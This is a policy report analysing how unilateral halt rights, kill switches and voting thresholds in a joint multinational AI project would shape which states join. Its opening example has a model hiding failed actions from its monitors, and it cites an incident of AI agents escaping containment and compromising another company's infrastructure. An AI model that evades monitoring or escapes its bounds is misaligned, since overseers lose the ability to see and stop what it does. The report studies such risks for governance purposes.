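# Unilateral halt rights in a joint AI project: which states they attract and which they deter

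## What a halt right is and why it affects who joins

In a joint AI project, several governments together fund and oversee the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The founders would have to decide what happens when members disagree about whether the work is safe. One option is a halt right, which is a member's power to stop the project's training or use of AI, by vote or by physical switch. A halt right is unilateral if one member can use it alone. Governments would study such a rule before signing, so it affects who joins the project as well as how it runs.

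### One training run under three rules

Suppose five states are ten weeks into a training run. The smallest member's safety institute has tested an intermediate version of the model and found that it hides failed actions from its monitoring software. That member's government wants to stop the run. The other four governments have the same test results but expect later training to remove the behaviour, and every idle week costs them money and lets competitors outside the project gain on them.

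If halting takes a simple majority, the worried government needs three votes and has one, so training continues and it keeps paying for a system it believes is dangerous. If halting takes two votes, it needs one ally, and the outcome depends on whichever of the other four governments is least confident in its position. If it has a unilateral halt right, it stops the run that day.

What differs between these cases is the halt threshold, the number or share of members that must agree before work stops. A low threshold for stopping is a high one for carrying on. In a project with n members and a threshold of k, the run is safe from a halt only while at least n − k + 1 members refuse to stop it. For the five states:

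| Rule | Votes needed to stop the run | Refusals needed to keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 | 3 |
| Low halt threshold | 2 | 4 |
| Unilateral halt right | 1 | 5 |

A unilateral halt right amounts to a rule that training continues only by unanimous consent. Some voting rules require votes to continue rather than votes to stop. Under those rules, what matters is the size of the blocking minority, the smallest group of members that can prevent a decision. If four of five members must approve the next stage of a training run, any two can block it.

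When states' votes carry different weights, counting states does not show who can halt the project. Under simple majority, a state with more than half the votes can stop the work alone, and can also continue it against the wishes of all the others. That state has a unilateral halt right that none of its partners share, even if the treaty doesn't use the term.

A project can also set different thresholds for different kinds of stop. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024), which discusses the governance of research projects rather than states, suggests requiring more than a third of the votes for a pause, more than half for a stop and more than two thirds for winding a project down. In safety-critical circumstances, it would let one person call a pause. Governments could adapt this by, for example, letting one member pause a run for a fortnight but requiring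 other members' support for a longer stop.

### Stopping work and refusing to approve it

A halt right looks arithmetically like an ordinary veto, but a veto applies at a point where the project needs permission. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto power in AI governance, finds this pattern in nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls. Non-proliferation rules, for example, restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry. For AI, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a speculative "start switch" for large training runs, which several parties would control through digital votes and vetoes.

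A member whose only power is over the start of a run must judge the model before it exists. In the example, that member had already consented when the worrying result came in week ten. A veto over deployment, the release of a finished model for use, may also come too late, because a model can do harm before its release. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, describes an internal test at OpenAI in July 2026. Some 1,200 AI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and broke out onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face.

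The two rules also differ when a government cannot decide. Its silence holds the project back if a run needs approval, but lets the run go ahead if runs continue until somebody halts them.

Refusing to start a training run leaves the members' money unspent, while halting it in week ten leaves expensive chips idle and a model half-trained. The state that called the halt may then be able to ask for something in return for lifting it. A halt right is therefore probably worth more to a worried member than a veto over the start, and is harder for the member with the most invested to accept.

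The effect of a unilateral halt right depends largely on who may restart the work. The right is an indefinite veto if the run stays down until the halting state agrees to resume, but it provides little more than time for argument if the other members can resume after a fixed period. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single project under a board that the US Congress would empower, proposes the second approach for halts by the project's staff. Any employee who fears an extreme and imminent risk can trigger a first halt. Longer pauses need increasingly senior approval, and before training resumes the technical teams must present a safety case, a documented argument that continuing would not pose intolerable risks. Existing law offers little guidance on halts and restarts. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China,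 Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven, with no complete account in any of them of when operation may resume.

Some proposals would stop AI work without giving any single government a halt right. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if its risks are unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having states restrict large-scale training and dangerous research from the outset. A cautious government might prefer either scheme to a joint project. But the decision to stop is made by a collective body or written into the treaty, so neither scheme raises the problem of one member acting against the wishes of the rest.

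### Legal rights and physical switches

A treaty can entitle a state to stop a training run without giving it the means to do so, and a state can have a switch that stops the run without being entitled to use it. Perez treats the switch as a technical device and stopping as a legal and institutional practice, and an episode from June 2026 shows how much the two can differ. On 12 June, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it could comply only by withdrawing both models from everyone. Full access did not return until 1 July.

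Halting a system takes both legal authority and technical capacity, and either can be missing. Perez used two language models to code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle, informational and economic harms mostly continued because nobody had the legal authority to intervene. With agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own, the main reason was a lack of technical capacity. These findings depend on how accurately the models coded the incidents, which involved commercial and public systems rather than a project between governments. Still, frontier training increasingly produces agentic systems, and a legal right to halt them looks weak without the technical capacity to do it.

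In a joint AI project, a state that has a legal right to halt the work but no physical switch depends on the government hosting the data centre to comply. If it has only a switch, it can stop the machines, but doing so breaches the agreement and it must expect retaliation. Even a member with both may not stop much, because a switch stops only the machines it controls, and a partner with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could continue elsewhere. The most detailed published design, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), relies on hardware and would give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres.

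*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that whoever holds a vote or a veto needs to know enough about a training run to judge it, and some of the details may be commercially sensitive. The paper suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to confirm a claim without revealing the data behind it, might help. Until such methods work at this scale, members need a right to inspect the project in order to use a halt right intelligently, and the member with the most advanced techniques has the most to keep secret.

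### Two claims about membership

This report focuses mainly on two kinds of member. The leading state is the member with the strongest AI capability of its own, so it has the most to lose if the project stalls. A cautious state, often a weaker one, fears being bound to a project whose dangers it cannot stop.

The first claim is that an easy halt reassures cautious states. If a halt requires many states to agree, a cautious state that joins puts its money, chips and reputation behind decisions that others make. With a unilateral halt right, it knows the others cannot outvote it on the question it cares about most, so it may sign an agreement it would otherwise refuse.

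The second claim is that an easy halt deters a leading state that fears a rival will use it. In the five-state example, the government calling the halt might also run a national AI programme some months behind the project. It cites the same test results as the small member did. Nobody outside that government can tell whether it believes the run is unsafe or wants time to catch up, and the leading state loses the same weeks either way. Even if every member acts in good faith, the more members hold the right, the more likely it is that one will judge a run unsafe when the others do not.

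*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines AI chips with built-in mechanisms that enforce agreed rules. It notes that if every party must approve the rules, any one of them can in effect block the whole industry. The study suggests this might be welcome, since AI development would then need the consent of all major stakeholders. It also considers "k of n" arrangements, in which a set number of parties, fewer than all, can change the rules, and any state that dislikes the result is guaranteed a minimum of permitted computing. It adds that major states would probably still find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. This prediction about governments is plausible, but the study does not test it.

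The claims also rest on assumptions about how members would use the right. Perez's simplest example of a stop is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station in Massachusetts and lay caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him. None of them pressed the button, and he later died. People can also press the button without cause, and the sudden stop can injure riders. A leading state worries about needless halts. The right reassures a cautious state only if that state is willing to use it, and a small government that relies on a larger partner for defence or trade might hesitate for a long time.

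### Outside options

Whether either effect changes the membership depends on each state's outside option, which is what it expects to get if it stays out. The participation condition is met when joining is worth at least as much to a state as its outside option. A state with a strong programme of its own can refuse terms that a state without one must accept, because it keeps nearly everything it had before if it refuses.

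For a state without such a programme, staying out may mean renting AI from companies that answer to another government. Foreign users saw the risk of this when Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June 2026 and they lost access for nearly three weeks. A government in that position might join a project without getting a halt right, as long as it got secure access.

A halt right can make a weak state feel much safer without affecting membership, because the state may have joined anyway. The right adds a member only if the state would otherwise have stayed out, either because it has a good enough alternative to joining or because it fears the project so much that it would rather go without. The leading state is easier to lose because it already has a good alternative, so a modest risk that another member will stall the project may be enough to keep it out.

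A state's outside options can change. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers", countries that cannot match the leaders' scale, could pool data, researchers and computing to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched a similar effort, the European Future AI Initiative. It combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to the French presidency (Élysée) in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The trade news service Telecompaper puts the initial funding at over €1 billion in *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

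A billion euros is roughly the budget needed to start training frontier models. *Frontier AI initiative*, a comment by the think tank Centre for Future Generations on an earlier plan for a European frontier laboratory, cites estimates that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets could train such models. It also puts the growth in development costs at 3.5 times a year, and at that rate a billion euros does not keep a laboratory at the frontier for long. The initiative somewhat improves its members' outside option, and so their power to ask for a halt right in a larger project, but it does not put them in the position of a leading state.

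An exit right, which lets a member leave the agreement and resume work on its own, also affects who joins. If the leading state can leave with its chips and a copy of the model, a halt would cause it only a delay and some diplomatic embarrassment, so it has less reason to refuse membership. But this gives the cautious state less assurance, because the leading state may restart a halted run in its own country.

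### What evidence there is

No joint AI project currently operates with a unilateral halt right. The European initiative comes closest to being a joint project, but it is not expected to start work until the second quarter of 2027. Neither the United States nor China belongs to it, so even a strong halt right in its rules would provide little evidence about whether a leading state would accept one.

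The evidence is therefore indirect. It consists of published designs for joint AI projects, worked calculations, formal theory about vetoes and membership, treaty statistics, and laboratory experiments. It also includes the history of joint technology projects and of treaties in which states bargained over similar powers, and governments' current statements about pausing AI.

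## What published designs for a joint AI project offer each state

Published designs for a joint AI project are limited evidence about which states would join. They show which terms well-informed researchers think a leading state would accept, and what they think other states need in return. These researchers do not speak for governments, and some of them build on one another's work, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

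### The votes in Forethought's design

In January 2026, Forethought published *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a design by the philosopher William MacAskill (2026). The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill borrows much of the structure from Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite organisation, and uses footnotes to discuss which terms governments might refuse. He calls the design a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

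Nine states would found the project. Five form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because of their role in making advanced chips. China could become an ordinary member later, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group because he presumes the US would not accept it as a founder.

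Under the draft treaty, no member could train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations unless the project approved and oversaw the run. A halt would therefore stop every member's frontier work at once, and a leading state that had joined would have no national programme to fall back on.

Each country's vote would be weighted by its equity. The US would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them, or a little under 2% each on average. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models. Companies and non-founding countries could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would not get a vote.

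Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US, with 52% of the votes, would make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting the values it is trained to follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. There are nine founders, so any four can block a major decision. The four chip-making founders could therefore block one together, even with perhaps 7 or 8% of the votes. The US could block one alone, because the other members' combined 48% is less than two-thirds.

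Stopping a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority would settle it. The US alone would therefore decide whether to stop a run.

Adding halts to the list would not help a cautious state, because a halt would then need two-thirds of the votes and the US could still refuse it. A cautious state would gain only if continuing a run past some checkpoint counted as a major decision. Any four founders could then stop the run by withholding their agreement.

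One provision of the draft treaty comes close to this. AI development would follow a responsible scaling policy, which ties increases in a model's capability to safety measures. Adopting the policy would take a supermajority of the votes. The US would need almost 15 percentage points from other countries, which could ask in return for conditions under which training must stop. But the draft also makes enforcement of the project's agreements a major decision, so the US could block a vote to enforce the policy once it took effect.

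The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but, unlike the main proposal, does not also require the founders' separate agreement. This omission may be an oversight, but it matters a great deal to the smaller founders because the draft as written would let the US deploy a model against the wishes of all eight other founders if non-founding countries with 15% of the votes sided with it.

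In some circumstances the US would hold just over two-thirds of the votes on its own. If companies bought the whole 23% of equity that is open to purchase, none of it would carry a vote, and the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes. The same would be true on the project's first day, before anyone had bought any of that equity, assuming that unsold equity does not vote.

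The draft also leaves unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. It lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of these countries would not be members. The table shows how much depends on these details.

| Equity that carries votes | Points that vote | US share of the votes | Does the US have two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | No |
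| All but the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All but the 23% open to purchase | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| The founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The US would hold two-thirds of the vote if the voting equity fell to 78 points. If countries in good standing vote, companies would have to buy 22 of the 23 points for this to happen, which seems unlikely in the long run. If those countries do not vote, 12 points would be enough. In either case, the founders' separate agreement would protect the smaller founders, since the US would still need the support of five of them.

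### Kill switches for every founder

The physical arrangements favour the US much less than the votes do. Half of the project's data centres would be in the US and the rest in other founding countries, and all would have kill switches that the leader of any founding state could use. New Zealand's prime minister could therefore stop a training run, even though New Zealand could never win a vote to stop one. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

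MacAskill includes the switches to guard against the US defecting by taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. He does not present them as a way to stop a dangerous training run. A founder could use its switch to halt a run after a worrying test result, but it might not have the right to. The design also doesn't specify whether the other founders could restart the machines. If they did, the founder that had halted the run could presumably halt it again.

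In a footnote, MacAskill concedes that the US plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". He offers a milder variant, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips. A founder that thinks others are breaking the agreement can destroy its own chips at any time, but not anyone else's.

How much power this gives a founder depends on the fractions, which MacAskill does not specify. If ownership followed equity, the average founder other than the US could destroy less than 2% of the chips, and all eight together could destroy 15%. If it followed the planned location of the data centres, the eight could destroy half, or about 6% each. Either way, a single cautious state could slow a run slightly but not stop it.

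Destroying chips is also expensive and permanent. A government that wanted to stall a rival would lose its own investment, so the variant discourages needless halts. It would also discourage a government that is sincerely worried but unsure, and that needs a way to stop for a few weeks while experts examine the evidence.

The footnote is the most direct support in any of these designs for the claim that a unilateral halt right deters a leading state, but it is thin support because it records one author's guess. The eight other founders that would hold the right are all US partners, and China is not among them. If the US would refuse even this group, fear of being stalled by a rival cannot be the whole explanation. Security may be part of it, because a hostile intelligence service could stop the project by compromising just one of nine governments.

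### Why states would join it

MacAskill argues that by joining, the US would share the costs, attract foreign researchers who might not want to help it dominate the world, and secure its supply of advanced chips. If it refused, the chip-making countries could withhold chips and lithography machines or supply them to China. Other countries could close their markets to American AI or build a rival project. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

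He also argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the US would give up little under the design and keep control of the vast majority of decisions. In another footnote, he assumes that the US would not accept less influence than the design gives it. The argument that the US gives up little works for the voting rules, but the kill switches would require it to give up much more. A US government that accepted the voting rules because it gave up little could reasonably reject the kill switches.

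MacAskill argues that the other states should join because, if the US builds AGI alone, they lose any control over it, may lose most of the benefits, and at worst face total disempowerment. This argument does not depend on a halt right. A halt right might matter more to a state with something to withhold. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, a critical supplier to the chip industry, and could ask for a lot in return for joining. MacAskill recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with the US, so that they can bargain for such terms together.

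One reader of the proposal objected that other countries would never accept it. The reader argued that the US could make most decisions against everyone else's wishes and the Five Eyes could make the major ones, which would amount to a permanent world dictatorship. China would want more say, and Europe has grown wary of the US since the dispute over Greenland.

The arithmetic in this objection is slightly off. The 67% of votes that the reader attributes to the Five Eyes belongs to all nine founders, and the Five Eyes alone would fall short of two-thirds if every share carried a vote. But the objection is still serious for countries outside the founding group. They would have few votes and could not block any decision on which the nine founders agreed. A cautious state among them would gain nothing from the proposal's halt right, because only the founders would have a switch.

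### Leaving the decision to the US

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, offers a similar group of countries less. He describes a partnership between the US, its democratic allies and private companies, with its computing clusters in the US. He considers making decisions by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes that partly reflect each state's contribution. He argues that all three risk either gridlock or the US being outvoted. He thinks the US government would more likely make the decisions itself, after notifying or consulting its partners.

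The allies would keep the power to leave. Belfield expects this to restrain the US, which would have to act in ways that most of its partners could accept, because it needs their money, researchers, energy and chips. He also suggests that the partners invest in stages, deciding after each training run whether to pay for the next, larger cluster. At recent rates of progress, they would make this decision every one to two years.

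This gives a cautious ally some influence over the next run but very little over the current one. If it announced its withdrawal in week ten of a dangerous run, the machines in the US would keep running. The threat to withdraw would be stronger if several allies that supply essential equipment made it together, but their withdrawal would still take months to have an effect, as chips failed to arrive.

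Belfield's design is probably the easiest of these for a US government to accept, but he rates an allied project as less feasible than a private or purely national one. If he is right, removing the allies' halt rights is not enough to make the US willing to join. It would still have to share access to the technology and accept a greater risk of espionage.

### Off-switches for a minority of states

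Early proposals paid less attention to who could halt the project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. The facility would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. The US and China might champion the project, and all other countries could take part.

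A cautious state might find that mandate more reassuring than a vote, since caution would be the facility's purpose. But someone would have to decide whether a proof of safety was good enough, and the paper contains no voting rules for that decision. It also sets aside whether a worldwide moratorium on other advanced AI is politically feasible, so it provides little evidence about what states would accept.

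The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, draws on MAGIC and is much more specific about halts. It would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources to concentrate most frontier computing in a few secure sites and coordinate AI development there. At first the organisation would have a strong executive, modelled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled those industries among recently warring countries in the 1950s.

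A sufficiently large minority of member states could overrule this executive, but only to pause AI progress. A minority could also operate remote off-switches on the computing hardware. The author suggests a threshold of around 30% of members as an illustration, but allows that the right figure might be higher, possibly above half. The threshold should be low enough that a group of states cannot protect a dangerous project by refusing to act, and high enough that one state or a handful cannot abuse the switch.

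Whether 30% meets both conditions depends on how many members there are:

| Members | Members needed to use the off-switch | Refusals needed to keep the machines running |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 30 | 9 | 22 |

In a project of three states, the rule gives each state a unilateral halt right. In a project the size of Forethought's founding group, three states could stop the work, which is surely only a handful. Each member counts equally, however much money it contributed, so these could be the three that had contributed least. The rule protects substantially against abuse only when the project has many members, and a new project would probably start with few.

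Some states would also have a unilateral option. The organisation would place its data centres in remote areas so that a country with suitable weapons could destroy them, as a last resort, without killing many people. Weak states would not have this option and would need to find enough allies to reach the threshold.

The author also argues that the US should give up its advantage because it has far more to lose by refusing. A US bid for dominance could frighten other nuclear powers into escalation, and competition would push governments everywhere to hand over decisions to AI systems before the systems were safe. The US might come to see this by itself, but to speed this up, France, the UK and the EU would announce in advance that they regarded certain AI developments outside a cooperative framework as a threat to their security. Their responses would begin with measures such as market restrictions,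 cyberattacks and sabotage, and could end with missile strikes on data centres. The idea extends *Superintelligence Strategy*, which predicts that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance.

These threats would make staying out of the project worse for the US without making the off-switch more attractive. The plan's reliance on them suggests that its author doubts the US would accept a 30% threshold on its merits.

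The threats are also hard to believe at present, because European governments would be threatening a much stronger ally. The author argues that France's nuclear arsenal would discourage retaliation, but thinks France is unlikely to adopt this approach before AI does much of AI research itself, and is unsure whether it would do more good than harm. The author's preferred fallback is a US-led alliance of democracies that would pause around the point when AI research becomes automated. This alliance is much closer to Belfield's partnership and has no 30% rule.

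### Halts between rivals

Two plans for US-China agreements deal with the leading state's objection differently. Neither would create a joint AI project, but both show what designers offer a leading state whose partner is also its main rival.

In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the US and China would initially be the only members of an executive council. The treaty's technical body could act quickly, but either country could veto its decisions. The other parties would have no such veto. The draft thus gives its strongest individual right to the two states that could most easily stay out, while cautious states would have to rely on the treaty's restrictions on AI development.

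*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal called Plan A, under which each country would regulate its own companies and be able to check what the others were doing. If the deal broke down, the rivals would destroy the computing capacity they had built since signing it. Each side might hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the US might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war.

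Under Plan A, each leading state lets a foreign state hold a switch over its AI programme and gets an equivalent switch in return. Forethought's design offers the US no such exchange, because the other founders have no comparable AI programmes for it to switch off. This may be another reason why the US would refuse to let even friendly governments hold switches. It also suggests that a leading state might be more willing to grant a halt right to a rival of similar strength than to a weaker partner, provided that both sides were equally exposed.

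Designers could also limit what a halt covers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests separating the chips that develop new AI from those that run finished models. States could veto only the use of the development chips, and fixed rules would prevent the other chips from being used for development. During a halt, the leading state would keep the income and public services that depend on existing models, and only its work on the next model would be delayed. A cautious state would give up little by agreeing to this if it feared training, but it would need a separate power over deployment if it feared a model already in use.

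### Projects without a leading state

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of bridge powers without the US or China, so it does not need to recruit a leading state. The memo estimates that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Members would share costs and have guaranteed access to advanced models, which no foreign government could withdraw.

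The memo leaves the choice of voting rules to the founding members and includes no halt right. Its general advice weighs against one. It calls for rapid decisions, warns against the lengthy consensus processes that have hampered some earlier multinational projects, and recommends giving the appointed leadership operational autonomy under the members' oversight.

This preference for speed makes sense for a project that begins behind its competitors. A halt would stop the bridge powers' work while American and Chinese companies carried on. It would protect a cautious member from dangers that arose within the partnership, but not from the more advanced systems outside it, so the halt right is less useful to a cautious state here than in a project that includes the leading state. A halt would still be expensive, since an idle computing cluster loses value as newer chips appear, and the memo projects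 that a leading cluster will cost about $20.6 billion by 2028.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) provides more of the rules for such a project. The proposed institution, named after the European particle physics laboratory, would start with countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. It would need an estimated €30–35 billion over its first three years.

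A board with one political representative from each member state would make the strategic decisions. Votes could partly reflect how much each country has invested, and a representative of the European Commission might break ties. Major decisions would require a weighted supermajority. The board would approve significant steps in scaling up or distributing models, on the advice of independent experts. Some strategic decisions, including changes to how the institution operates, could need supermajorities of both the founders and the full membership. The report leaves the exact thresholds to negotiation.

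These rules would let a blocking minority refuse permission for a larger model or for its release. If the supermajority were two-thirds, for example, countries with just over a third of the weighted votes could block either. No single member would have the right to halt a run the board had already approved. An executive director would make day-to-day decisions, and the report keeps governments out of them to prevent political interference. A government that became worried in week ten of a run would have to persuade the director to stop it, or persuade enough of the board to replace the director.

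The institution would also adopt a plan that specifies in advance which extra checks apply once AI reaches certain levels of capability. A cautious member could try to have a lower halt threshold written into this plan, to take effect only when models become dangerous enough to justify it. The report also proposes penalties for misconduct, from a temporary loss of voting rights to expulsion, and counts deliberate obstruction of the institution's mission as serious misconduct. This could deter a member from stalling the project in bad faith, but it could also frighten a small state out of objecting in good faith, since the other members would judge its motives.

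The table compares the designs for joint development. Those that would let a single state or a minority halt training either describe US agreement as doubtful or rely on pressure to bring the US in.

| Design | Who can halt training | Who can block deployment | Whom it hopes to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's proposal | The US by vote; any founder by kill switch | The US alone; any four founders, though the draft treaty omits this; countries with more than a third of the votes | The US and eight partners as founders; China and others later |
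| Forethought's proposal, milder variant | The US by vote; other founders can destroy only their own chips | As above | As above, with less risk of a US refusal |
| Belfield's allied partnership | The US; allies can only withdraw | The US | The US, its democratic allies and AI companies |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | The organisation; around 30% of members; militarily capable states by force | The organisation, which approves and monitors uses; around 30% of members by off-switch | Willing European states first, then all states, including the US and China |
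| Bridge-power Blueprint | Left to the founders | Left to the founders | Bridge powers, without the US or China |
| CERN for AI | The management; no separate right for members | A minority large enough to deny the board a weighted supermajority | EU and EEA countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada |
| MAGIC | The facility, if it cannot prove safety | No voting rule; the facility must verify safety before release | The US, China and all other willing states |

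## A worked example of how the threshold decides who joins

This numerical example shows how a halt threshold affects membership. The inputs are invented, so the results show how the two sides' demands fit together but do not predict what any government would do.

A leading state is considering a joint AI project with nine partners. In a given year, eight of them each have a 5% chance of asking for a halt. The ninth is a rival of the leading state and has a 50% chance. All nine decide independently, and the leading state never asks for a halt. To the leading state, a project that runs without a halt is worth 100, a halt lowers that value by 50, and going alone is worth 80.

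### What the leading state would accept

The chance of a halt depends on how many partners ask in the same year.

| Requests in the year | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.95^8 | 33.2% |
| Exactly one: the rival | 0.5 × 0.95^8 | 33.2% |
| Exactly one: another partner | 0.5 × 8 × 0.05 × 0.95^7 | 14.0% |
| Exactly two: the rival and another partner | 0.5 × 8 × 0.05 × 0.95^7 | 14.0% |
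| Exactly two: neither is the rival | 0.5 × 28 × 0.05^2 × 0.95^6 | 2.6% |
| Three or more | The remainder | 3.2% |

If one request is enough, the chance of a halt is the sum of every row except the first, or about 67%. If two members must ask, it is about 20%, and if three must ask, about 3%. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy suggests a 30% threshold for its off-switches, which is three of ten members.

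If p is the chance of a halt, joining is worth 100 − 50p to the leading state. That comes to about 67 under a unilateral halt right, 90 under the two-member rule and 98 under the three-member rule. Going alone is worth 80, so the leading state joins under the two-member and three-member rules but not under the unilateral right. Its participation condition, 100 − 50p ≥ 80, holds when p is at most 40%.

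Including the rival is enough to make the leading state reject the unilateral right, but only just. Without the rival, the other eight partners would still cause a halt in 34% of years, and joining under a unilateral right would be worth 83. With the rival included, the leading state accepts the unilateral right only if the rival's chance of asking for a halt is below about 10%.

The result also depends on the value of going alone. If that value is 65, the leading state would accept all three rules, and if it is 95, the state would accept only the three-member rule. Other states can change this value. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models sanctions in which two countries compete for the support of a third, whose outside option when dealing with one bidder depends partly on what the other offers. Similarly, partners that could build a rival project together would make going alone less attractive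 to the leading state.

### What a cautious state would accept

Now suppose one of the eight ordinary partners is a cautious state that has found signs of danger in a training run. It asks for a halt and needs to know whether the request will succeed. Each of its eight fellow partners, including the rival, has a 30% chance of agreeing.

Under a unilateral right, its request always succeeds. Under the two-member rule, it needs at least one of the eight to agree. The chance that none does is 0.7^8, or about 6%, so the request succeeds 94% of the time. Under the three-member rule, it needs at least two to agree. The chance that exactly one does is 8 × 0.3 × 0.7^7, or about 20%. Subtracting this and the 6% chance that none agrees leaves a 74% chance of success.

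If the cautious state insists on 90%, it rejects the three-member rule. The leading state has already rejected the unilateral right, so only the two-member rule suits both.

This depends on how likely the other eight partners are to agree. For the two-member rule to give the cautious state a 90% chance of a halt, each partner must be at least 25% likely to support its request. If the partners depend on the leading state for their defence and are each only 2% likely to agree, the chance that at least one supports the request is 1 − 0.98^8, or 15%, and no rule suits both states.

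| Members who must ask | Chance of a halt in a year | Value of joining to the leading state | Cautious state's success if others agree at 30% | Cautious state's success if others agree at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 90 | 94% | 15% |
| 3 | 3% | 98 | 74% | 1% |

A state that would be safe outside the project might insist on 90% if it expected to face one such danger, and if failing to stop it would do ten times as much harm as membership does good. If the project would go ahead without the state and the danger would reach every country, an unstopped run would harm the state just as much whether or not it had joined. Even a 15% chance of stopping the run would then be better than none, so the state should join under any of the rules.

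### Mistaken halts and the unilateralist's curse

A unilateral right would produce needless halts even if every partner cared only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which anyone can launch an initiative that affects everybody. Each member estimates its value with random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful and each of the N members has a probability p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This chance approaches 1 as the group grows, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

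When any member can spoil an initiative, the same mathematics applies with the sign reversed, and the most pessimistic member decides. Suppose a training run is worth continuing, with a true value one standard deviation of the partners' errors above zero. Each partner then has a 16% chance of judging it harmful. The chance of a mistaken halt is 16% if only one partner holds a unilateral halt right, about 50% if four do, and 79% if all nine do.

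Raising the threshold sharply reduces these mistakes. With nine partners, the chance of a mistaken halt is 43% if two must ask for it, 16% if three must and less than 1% if five must. A vote of five out of nine would also stop an equally dangerous run more than 99% of the time. In this model, majority voting gives a cautious state nearly everything it wants. Bostrom and colleagues suggest it as one remedy for the curse.

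But in the model, all members are equally good judges whose errors are independent and unbiased. A cautious state that expects its partners to agree with it 2% of the time does not see them that way. It may think they are protecting their investment or are afraid to offend the leading state.

One of the two kinds of mistake may also do much more harm than the other. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that a group should require more approvals as the harm from accepting something bad grows. In a joint AI project, that means fewer objections should be enough to stop a run. If a dangerous run could do far more damage than a needless halt, the best threshold for halting may be well below a majority.

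Governments could instead keep the unilateral right and use it sparingly. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that in one version of their model, with four members, each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. For halts, this would mean ignoring mildly bad test results and acting only on alarming ones. A leading state might then trust its allies with the right, but it could not easily check whether a rival was using the right sparingly.

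Bostrom and colleagues discourage lone dissent but concede that lone dissenters have often done good, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their advice. Another point in favour of halts is that members can usually undo them. A needless halt wastes time and money, while the harm from a run that should have stopped may be permanent.

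### Alarms that come together or not at all

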